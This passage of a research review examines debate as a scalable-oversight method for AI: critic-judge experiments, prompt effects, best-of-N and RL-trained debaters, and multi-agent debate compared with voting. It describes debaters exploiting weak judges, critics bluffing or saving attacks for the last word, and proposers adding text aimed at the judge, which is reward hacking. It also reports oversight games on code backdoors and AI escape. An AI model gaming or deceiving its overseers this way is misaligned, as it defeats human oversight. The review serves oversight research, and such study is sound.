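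With *c* = 0.89, the formula gives an accuracy of 83% for the judge, but the judge's actual accuracy after programming debates was 88%. The simplification is therefore good enough only for a rough estimate.

A selection effect also limits the calculation, because critics are more often wrong on hard problems, where the judge would also do badly without them. The wrong critiques did no harm if the judge would have scored 0.466 on those problems without them, but they did a lot if it would have scored 0.70. Elasky and colleagues similarly warn against comparing different pairings, because a better critic fails less often and probably on harder problems. Showing the same judge a right and a wrong critique of the same solution would separate the effect of the critique from the difficulty of the problem.

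The critic and judge in each pairing also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. A reader of the post suggested testing judges from other families. Elasky and colleagues planned to do so, and thought shared blind spots were more likely to matter than any advantage related models have in understanding each other.

### A stronger judge and a simpler prompt

Pairings differ in many ways at once, so Elasky and colleagues also changed the judge alone. They had Qwen3.5-122B judge its own finished programming transcripts in place of Qwen3.5-35B. They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt, which left out the original's instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and to trace an example itself, as well as its request for a concrete failing input before any rejection.

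| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1, solution alone | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, full debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

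Scores with debate were nearly the same in all four rows. The gain from debate shrank because the judge did better without it, as theory predicts for a judge that can check the whole solution. The first row also favors debate in one respect, because the smaller judge did better with a critic than the larger judge did alone.

About half of the original 14-point gain depended on a prompt that lowered the baseline score, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They had tried the simpler prompt after noticing that the judge sometimes overruled the proposer and critic when both had correctly called a program sound. In one such case, the judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that. The instruction to look for a counterexample may have encouraged the judge to invent one.

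Simplifying the prompt does not always help. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, it lowered the score in every format, partly because the judge produced more verdicts that the software could not read. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the test on the logic puzzles, so the gains there may also depend on the prompt.

### Debate without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested what the later speeches contributed by giving the judge only the solution and the first critique. Removing the later speeches changed macro-F1 by less than 2 points in either direction in the five pairings where debate had helped. In the May data, the three judges that had gained from debate reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of problems.

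The weakest pairing was the exception. In programming, rebuttals made Qwen3-4B switch from rejection to approval on 104 problems and from approval to rejection on 28, but its error rate barely changed. In mathematics, its macro-F1 was 5 points lower with rebuttals than without.

Rebuttals have little effect for the tokens and money they use. A full programming debate with the larger Qwen pair used about 60,000 tokens per problem, compared with 31,000 for a single critique. For the Gemini pair on logic puzzles, the estimated cost per puzzle was $0.49 with rebuttals and $0.13 without.

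A reply lets the proposer point out a critic's mistake, but the critic may not accept the correction. Critics invented an objection to between 3% and 11% of the programming solutions, but to fewer than 2% of the logic solutions, where a false claim is easier to test against the worked examples. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program but left out an update at the end of each loop, so it predicted the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

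In theory, later rounds help by narrowing the dispute, but a good first critique in this format already names one input or cell to check, which may leave little to narrow. The comparison therefore does not rule out that rebuttals would help with a long argument that no single counterexample can refute. It also does not cover training, where later speeches may have other uses.

### An audit before deployment

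Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before they rely on debate to label solutions. The audit has four steps:

1. Collect a small sample of solutions from the intended kind of task, with reliable labels for which are correct.
2. Measure how well the critic classifies them, and how well the judge does when it sees only the solution.
3. Review the judge's verdicts to see whether it still does its own checking once it has read a critique.
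4. Use debate only if the critic is clearly better and the judge checks what it says.

The audit takes little effort, and it would have given the right answer for the five pairings in the preprint. But Elasky and colleagues derived the rule from those same pairings, and they call it a hypothesis. The audit also requires correct labels, which are hardest to get for the tasks where developers most want debate, such as judging a research plan. A developer could pay experts to label a small sample, but would have to assume the rest of the tasks are similar.

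Incorrect labels in a benchmark can make debate look much worse than it is. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the judge approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. They now blame the benchmark, because a later review found problems with 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. January 1 to January 10 makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, which the benchmark counted as an error.

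A related problem in mathematics is that a solution can reach the right final number through an unjustified step. A critic who correctly objected to that step would be marked wrong under the answer key. The May preprint excluded mathematics because pilot debates revealed this problem. The June mathematics results still depend on final answers, which is another reason to trust them less than the results for programming and logic.

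### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, raised two objections in comments on the post. The first was that debate might raise macro-F1 merely by making the judge less agreeable.

In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they approved solutions as often as Qwen3.5-35B did in programming. Qwen3.5-35B approved 86.4% of solutions after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Random verdicts at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.487 and 0.498, respectively. The lower approval rate thus accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gain.

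They also measured the gains with Youden's J, a rescaled balanced accuracy on which any judge that guesses at random scores 0. All five gains remained significant. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in logic and in programming with the larger Qwen pair.

This answers the objection for those pairings, but less fully for mathematics, where the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. Macro-F1 probably exaggerates this improvement.

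Michael's second objection was that the format is not really debate. He wrote that if the critic may agree and both models can win, it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and he argued that research on oversight should test models that are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues accept the description. They chose the format partly so that consultancy would be a fair baseline, and they plan to train models in both this game and one that only one side can win. In the collaborative game, they would reward and penalize the models when they disagree, and penalize both when they agree on a wrong solution.

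Given this objection, the results are good evidence that an honest and capable second opinion helps a weaker judge, but they do not show that the judge could withstand a critic that tries to mislead it. The judge seems unlikely to do so, since it is right less than half the time when its critic is wrong.

### Letting the debaters settle the question

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a procedure that goes beyond letting the critic agree and allows both models to change their answers. In each of up to five turns, each model lists the points of conflict, decides who has the stronger case on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. The judge reads the final positions and chooses an answer.

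Two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, answered multiple-choice questions from the expert-level sets GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 questions that exactly one model in the pair had answered correctly. The main judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B, could see each question in full but answered only about 20% correctly without help.

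| Procedure | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Fixed sides can make a debate pointless. In one debate, the question was which intermediate result helps to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds, during which it called Claude's solution valid and never found one of its own. In disagreement resolution, it could have changed its answer after the first turn.

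To test whether judge ability mattered, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge of the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the three judges on each question set by their unaided accuracy. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the lowest-ranked judge, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two higher ranks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a conflict that only confuses a weak one.

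However, the ranking is a rough measure of ability. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% unaided and Gemma-3-4B scored 26.2%, a difference of two questions out of 126. Gemma ranked higher, yet cooperation raised its GPQA score by 15.9 points and GPT-4o-mini's by only 3.6.

Cooperation also helps a weak judge mostly by leaving it little to do. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted all but two of 607 agreed answers. The accuracy of the procedure is therefore approximately

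P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × P(the judge picks the right one).

The judge's ability affects only the second term, which covers at most 4% of the questions. In practice this is close to debate without a judge, and it has the same risk that the models agree on a wrong answer and nobody corrects them. Disagreement resolution was right 62.1% of the time, while the simpler rule of always taking the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

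Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions chosen so that each model was initially right about half the time, and cooperation still won in 11 of 12 conditions. Cooperation is therefore a better procedure than fixed-side debate for weak judges, provided that both models are honest, which Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume.

### How judges and debaters improve with general ability

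Jiang and colleagues compared three judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead looked for a trend across many models. They treated oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to catch a problem, and an opponent, which tries to get past it. In the debate version, the judge is the guard and the debaters are the opponent. Each model received one Elo rating as judge, *J*, and another as debater, *D*, with

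P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating. On TruthfulQA, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not better debaters. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results, while on BoolQ neither rating changed much as general Elo rose. The lack of change for debaters makes sense if the debater with the right answer improves as much as its opponent.

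This need not conflict with the finding that a better critic makes debate more useful. The critic in the 2026 experiments chose its side, so a more capable critic was right more often, whereas when debaters are assigned opposing sides, one of them is always wrong. The rising line for judges does not show that stronger judges gain more from debate, because they would also do better without it and the ratings do not include judging without debate.

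Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how well a chain of models could oversee a much stronger one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step must succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. Adding steps makes the gap between models at each step smaller but creates more chances to fail, and Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game.

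Oversight had a 51.7% chance of succeeding in debate when the system under oversight had a general rating 400 points above its overseer's. With that gap, the stronger model would win about 91% of ordinary contests. The chance of success was 13.5% in Mafia, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in stopping a simulated AI from escaping. All four rates fall further when the system under oversight is even stronger.

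Debate has a large lead, but part of it may come from the rules. Engels and colleagues modeled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, where each question had two possible answers. A judge who guesses wins half the time, slightly less than the 51.7% that Engels and colleagues estimated for debate.

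## Experiments that optimise or train the debaters

Most of the debaters in the experiments so far were prompted, not trained, and at most their speeches were selected from several drafts. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in which debaters are rewarded for winning. A judge that handles ordinary speeches well may fail on speeches that thousands of training steps have optimised to win its approval.

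A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of a proposer's solutions are correct, 45% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong in a way that the judge finds more convincing than a correct solution. Best-of-N sampling draws N solutions and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. The result is correct if the sample contains no misleading solution and at least one correct one:

P(correct) = 0.95ᴺ − 0.45ᴺ

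Accuracy is then 50% for N = 1 and 77% for N = 4, but it falls to 60% for N = 10 and 36% for N = 20, while the judge's rating of the chosen solution keeps rising. This is judge exploitation, in which a debater wins more verdicts through the judge's errors rather than through better answers. A critic might prevent this by exposing misleading solutions. If it exposed four out of five, only 1% of all solutions would still mislead the judge, and accuracy for N = 20 would be 82%.

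When debate is used to train a model, proposer accuracy matters more than judge accuracy, because the developer would probably use the proposer alone afterwards. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so they could only look for better verdicts. A proposer that writes its own solutions can itself become more accurate, even if the judge is often wrong, as long as the judge approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

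Some researchers train debaters on known answers. *MADA-RL* (2026), for example, describes a method that rewards a critic for being right more often than the models whose answers it has read. The main experiments below reward debaters according to a judge's verdicts and use known answers only for comparison, because they test whether debate could train models on questions without an answer key.

### Selection as a substitute for training

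Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely. Arcadia Alignment imitated this effect without changing any weights, by applying best-of-N sampling to every speaker in a debate. The procedure has five steps:

1. The debater model writes 50 solutions to a question.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each solution, or 2,500 in all.
3. It writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, or 50,000 in all.
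4. The judge reads each transcript and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
5. Working backward, the procedure favors the rebuttals with the highest scores, then the critiques that leave the proposer with the lowest scores, and finally the solutions that still score highest.

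The strength of this preference is adjustable. If the 50 solutions have ranks from 1 (lowest score) to 50 (highest), best-of-*n* sampling picks the solution of rank *r* with probability

(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top solution has a 2% chance for *n* = 1, 18% for *n* = 10 and 33% for *n* = 20. Researchers can therefore increase the optimisation pressure on the proposer, the critic or both by raising *n*, without generating new text. Generating the initial text takes about 52,500 model calls per question, which cost roughly $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. Judging added about $3.

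Suppose the judge sees two solutions without critiques and gives the wrong one 0.9 and the correct one 0.7. A proposer that picks the solution with the higher score picks the wrong one. Now suppose each solution receives two critiques, the judge scores the solution once with each, and one critique of the wrong solution finds the flaw. The wrong solution scores 0.8 and 0.2, and the correct one scores 0.7 and 0.6. With a random critique, the wrong solution averages 0.50 and the correct one 0.65. With the most damaging critique, they score 0.2 and 0.6. The proposer picks the correct solution in both cases, so in this example the critic helps, but selecting its most damaging critique adds nothing.

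Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check). Sonnet 4.6 solved each question in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts, which left room for improvement. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. Arcadia also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges.

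### What the critic and the rebuttal contributed

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, as in the calculation above. A critique reduced exploitation of the judge on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, so the proposer won less often and was right more often.

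A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the proposer won more debates with worse answers. This may be because disputes about Lean often concern whether its library contains a particular lemma. The judge had to answer in one word and could not look this up, so a confident denial from the proposer may have persuaded it.

Debate's gains on programming and grid puzzles remained when Arcadia Alignment gave proposers without a critic a thinking budget to match the longest debate, so extra text does not explain them. On Lean proofs, the same budget helped more than debate did. More thinking raised the starting accuracy in all three subjects, but in two of them accuracy still fell as selection became stronger.

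Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference to proposer accuracy in any subject, and neither did choosing the best rebuttal. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Stronger selection also makes the estimates less precise, because they depend on fewer critiques.

In the condition without critic selection, a solution's score was its average over all 50 critiques, so this result doesn't show that one ordinary critique is enough. In a follow-up analysis, averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging ones had almost none, except on programming problems with rebuttals. An untrained critic might therefore be much less useful to a developer who can generate only one critique per solution.

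Results also differed between problems. Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critiques included a specific counterexample. One of these problems asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a star with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed a formula from the single sample in the problem statement. In a weak critique, the critic tested several small cases and found that the formula seemed to fit, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In a stronger critique, the critic tested two arms of length 1, for which the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true value is 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

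Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5. The first step always reaches the end of one arm. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. Both the program and the critic's arithmetic were wrong. Selecting counterexamples by the judge's score rewards them for being convincing, so a similar error could also cause a correct program to be rejected.

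Other features of the design may have made the critics weaker than they would be in practice. Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. Limiting the judge to a one-word answer seems to have mattered less. When Arcadia let the Qwen judge reason in writing about the programming problems, accuracy rose when there was no critic but hardly changed in the other conditions.

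### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't show whether a debater would learn a tactic that fools the judge on many questions. Reinforcement learning can show this because each update changes the model's behavior across questions. A 2026 experiment trained two instances of Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate competition problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset.

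In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic assessed it. The four-turn version added a rebuttal and a final speech from the critic. The experimenters compared both versions with consultancy, in which the proposer trained against the judge alone, and with training on known answers, which they expected to set an upper limit.

With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, both debate versions produced proposers that were more accurate than those from consultancy but less accurate than those trained on known answers. The differences disappeared when the judge was the debaters' own model. That judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly before training, so a critic could add little.

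The judges' verdicts became less accurate even as the proposer's solutions improved. In the four-turn version with the weak judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in strong language whether or not they contained a mistake. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely. The proposer could keep learning because the training method compared each of its eight attempts at a question with the average of all eight, so a correct solution only had to score above that average.

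The experiment is therefore encouraging for training a proposer, but it gives reason to doubt the judge afterwards. Neither finding is secure, because the curves come from a single random seed. The experimenters also put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they did not test an untrained critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* raises another objection: the starting model had nearly mastered MATH, which is probably why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Under such a limit, a model may improve by learning to be concise rather than by learning mathematics.

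### The advantage of speaking last

The experimenters blamed the unfounded criticism on the game's rules, under which the critic gained only from rejections and always spoke last. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Older judge models had a similar weakness without any training of the debaters. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last. *Debatrix* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 judged competition debates between four teams, it always chose one of the two teams that spoke later, usually the last. The suggested explanation is that the last speaker can refute everyone else without being refuted.

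In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that having the last word had no significant effect on judge accuracy. Their debaters were assigned sides and received no training, so they had no incentive to save an argument for the end. Speaking last may do little harm until a debater learns to use it. The advantage of speaking last also seems to depend on having a judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports on debates without a judge, in which a strong model and two weak ones spoke in turn. The strong model had 21 percentage points more influence on the final majority when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

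The experimenters proposed two remedies. Both debaters could write their final statements at the same time, or the critic could receive a large penalty when the proposer shows that an objection is unfounded. They had not tried either remedy when they published, and they were unsure whether such changes would lead to a sound protocol or only to subtler exploitation.

### A larger training experiment

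A team at Google DeepMind led by Kenton then trained more capable models on harder problems. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. RLAIF, in the paper's title, stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the team uses "reward hacking" for what this report calls judge exploitation.

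The problems resembled those of the AIME, a difficult American high school competition. The judge model solved about two thirds of them alone. The debater model started slightly below that level but passed it early in training, which made the judge the weaker of the two. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six favored the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

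| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with one critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Training on known answers beat training without a critic by 4.7 percentage points, and a critic recovered part of that difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The recovered share is less certain than the 2.1-point gain. The DeepMind team pooled three training runs without a critic and four with one, but had only one run trained on known answers. The recovered share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic improved the peak, but warns that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

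The difference after the peak was more important, because on a task without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the Matthews correlation between the verdicts and the truth fell too. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the correlation persisted for much longer.

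Late in the training without a critic, the judge approved a wrong answer to the following problem. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the letters left after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But if letters 2 and 5 are left, the order could be 9-5-2, 5-9-2, 5-2-9 or, if letter 9 is already done, 5-2. Counting all such cases gives 704. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning step by step before approving it.

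Proposers without a critic also learned to add text that addressed the judge rather than the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer trained with a critic did not show these habits late in training, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

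### Rewards against instructions

The DeepMind team prompted the critic either to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics behaved the same with either prompt. They rarely conceded, and they mixed real objections about skipped steps with quibbles about the wording of the problem. Critics in the proposer-critic format of Elasky and colleagues had no reason to attack a solution they thought correct, but a prompt alone probably would not keep a critic honest if training rewarded it for every rejection.

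When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, training with this reward still brought it back to about its usual peak accuracy, evidently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. With a weakened judge, the proposer recovered even when the critic was also told to mislead, although the verdicts were less reliable. The team calls this a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

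The critic stopped improving early. To find out whether it lacked the ability to do better, the team fixed the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using known answers. A critic trained to classify solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one trained to persuade the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The critic could evidently learn to recognize mistakes but had more trouble convincing the judge of them. The judge may have stuck too closely to its first impression, or its verdicts may have varied too much for the critic to learn from them.

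In preliminary tests, training with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimizing the critic adds nothing. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Arcadia's proposer chose among 50 existing solutions to one question, whereas a proposer in training can keep adapting to a fixed critic until it learns what the critic misses. Arcadia also averaged over 50 critiques, which gave its untrained critic an advantage.

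Another DeepMind result supports the first explanation. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. The team attributes this to the judge having similar weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Best-of-N sampling within a single question can't reveal whether a debater would learn to exploit these shared weaknesses, so its null result is weak evidence about the effect of a long training run.

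### Rebuttals for a weaker judge

To test whether a weaker judge needs more debate, the DeepMind team removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. Training without a critic now quickly led to exploitation of the judge. Adding one critique helped keep verdicts reliable and made the proposer more accurate, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped further with both. A proposer trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage.

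This is the clearest evidence so far that how much another speech helps depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that, without training, rebuttals made almost no difference for their judges. A trained critic gives the proposer more to rebut. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the DeepMind critic relied mostly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed.

But a rebuttal also gives the proposer the last word instead of the critic, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of another argument from the benefit of the critic no longer speaking last. The four-turn version on MATH also had a rebuttal, but the critic spoke after it, and the verdicts still got worse. Running the weakened judge with simultaneous final statements would help distinguish the two effects.

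The speeches were disappointing. In the version with rebuttals, the critic kept bluffing and the proposer replied in emphatic, accusatory language. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details than it had without rebuttals, and the proposer's initial solutions improved. Training on debates may therefore produce a good proposer even when the debates are a poor guide to the truth.

### Word limits on critics

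These benefits did not appear by default. In early DeepMind runs without a length limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate. Long criticism persuaded the judge more easily, a bias GPT-4-Turbo also showed as a judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Once a critic wins regardless of the solution, the proposer gets almost no reward for being right and has little to learn from.

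The team therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt included the limit, and a debater that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or to either side's private reasoning, so the critic could reason at length before writing a short objection.

In one debate about the smallest possible value of a product, the proposer derived a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that, at the bound, a certain cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three positive ones. This was enough for the judge to reject the solution.

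The word limit that stops a critic from overwhelming the judge also stops it from giving the longer explanation that a subtle error may need. The DeepMind team regards this as a serious drawback, although their measurements did not show it, since runs at each of the three limits had similar peak accuracy. Mathematics with a single final answer may hide the problem, because one wrong step is often enough to invalidate a solution. An objection to a long report or a research plan could depend on several connected points that do not fit into 150 words. Raising the limit is not an easy remedy, because at 150 words the critic already became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

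Presentation also sways human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles, such as longer or with more jargon, and left the other side's unchanged. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one style. It also used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary differences in style would probably matter less. But training also favours speeches that sway a judge, so the selected debates are the relevant ones for trained debaters.

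### Rounds, judges and subjects compared

The table shows how each addition affected proposer accuracy. The baseline for the effects of a critique is a proposer optimised or trained against the judge alone.

| Subject and method | Judge | Critique | Further speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, best-of-N | Open models weaker than the debater | Helped | Rebuttal helped |
| Grid puzzles, best-of-N | Open models weaker than the debater | Helped | Rebuttal helped |
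| Lean proofs, best-of-N | Open models weaker than the debater | Helped | Rebuttal did harm |
| MATH, training | Llama 3.1 8B | Helped | Four-turn version also beat consultancy |
| MATH, training | Same model as the debaters | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Harder competition problems, training | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Helped | Rebuttal added nothing |
| Harder competition problems, training | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, weakened | Helped | Rebuttal helped |

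A first critique is the most dependable addition, helping in every row except the one where the judge hardly needed it. The effect of further speeches is less consistent, and judge strength explains only part of the variation. The DeepMind comparison is the best test of judge strength because it changed the judge but kept the problems and the debater model the same. In the MATH experiment, the stronger judge also left less room for improvement, and Arcadia Alignment's three subjects differ in difficulty as well.

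The Lean result suggests that a rebuttal may not always be safe when the judge is weak. A rebuttal helps such a judge when it corrects a false accusation, but misleads the judge when it explains away a real flaw. Which happens more often depends on what the judge can check, and a line of arithmetic is easier to check than a claim about a software library.

In theory, the reason to add rounds is that debaters can use them to split a dispute into smaller claims, but none of these experiments required debaters to do this. Guan and Hou (2026) did train a model on prover-estimator debate, and reported in *When Debate Fails* that it settled into degenerate strategies. However, the model had only about one billion parameters and sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training.

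All the subjects in the table also have answers that software can check, and the DeepMind team expects persuasion to be harder to tell from sound reasoning where no such check exists. In their mathematics task, however, the judge had to rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so finding a flaw in the reasoning did not settle the verdict. The judge then had to work out the answer itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

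## Benchmark studies of debate without a judge

Judge-free debate can beat a majority vote over the agents' first answers only if the agents' revisions fix more mistakes than they introduce.

### The 2023 results

Du, Li and colleagues, who introduced the usual procedure, ran most of their experiments with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67% for a single agent to 82% after debate on arithmetic problems with six numbers, and from 77% to 85% on GSM8K. Debate also improved factual accuracy, from 64% to 71% on MMLU and from 66% to 74% on short biographies of computer scientists. In some debates, all the agents started with wrong answers and still reached the right one, which a vote over their first answers cannot do.

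Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose with the number of agents. It also rose with the number of rounds up to four, then leveled off. Prompts that made the agents slower to accept one another's answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

A gain of 8 percentage points on only about 100 GSM8K questions may be partly luck. A larger problem is that the debates used more model calls than a single answer or a vote over the agents' first answers.

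### Voting over the same number of answers

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-3.5 and compared debate with voting over the same number of answers. Three agents produce six answers after one round of debate and nine after two.

| Answers written | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
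| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and a vote over three answers achieved almost all of debate's improvement over that figure. The second round of debate added nothing, while adding three more independent answers to the vote raised its accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

Broader comparisons have produced mostly similar results. Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that debate systems did not reliably beat voting or other ways of combining several answers, although some did after tuning. Performance depended heavily on how strongly the prompt told agents to agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Debate often did worse than voting, or even than a single answer with step-by-step reasoning, while using much more computation.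 Choi and colleagues, who derived the martingale result for judge-free debate, also found that voting alone accounted for most of the gains.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran three debate methods on 13 datasets with nine models, using up to 500 questions from each dataset. The next table compares Du and colleagues' method, run with three agents for two rounds, to a majority vote over five answers. The figures are averages over the seven text-only datasets.

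| Model | One answer with reasoning | Vote over five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| InternLM3 8B | 59.9% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.1% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.8% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Debate gained an average of 1.9 points over one answer, 0.6 more than voting alone, which gained 1.3. This comparison slightly favors debate, because three agents write six answers in two rounds, or nine if the first answers do not count as a round. Each agent also has to read the others' answers, so a debate of six answers takes more compute than six independent answers.

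The benchmark is from 2026, but its models are small or at least a generation old, so these figures don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 are better at revising their answers.

### More agents or more rounds

Li and colleagues also varied the number of agents. For this they used Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that can read images, on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures.

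| Number of agents | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

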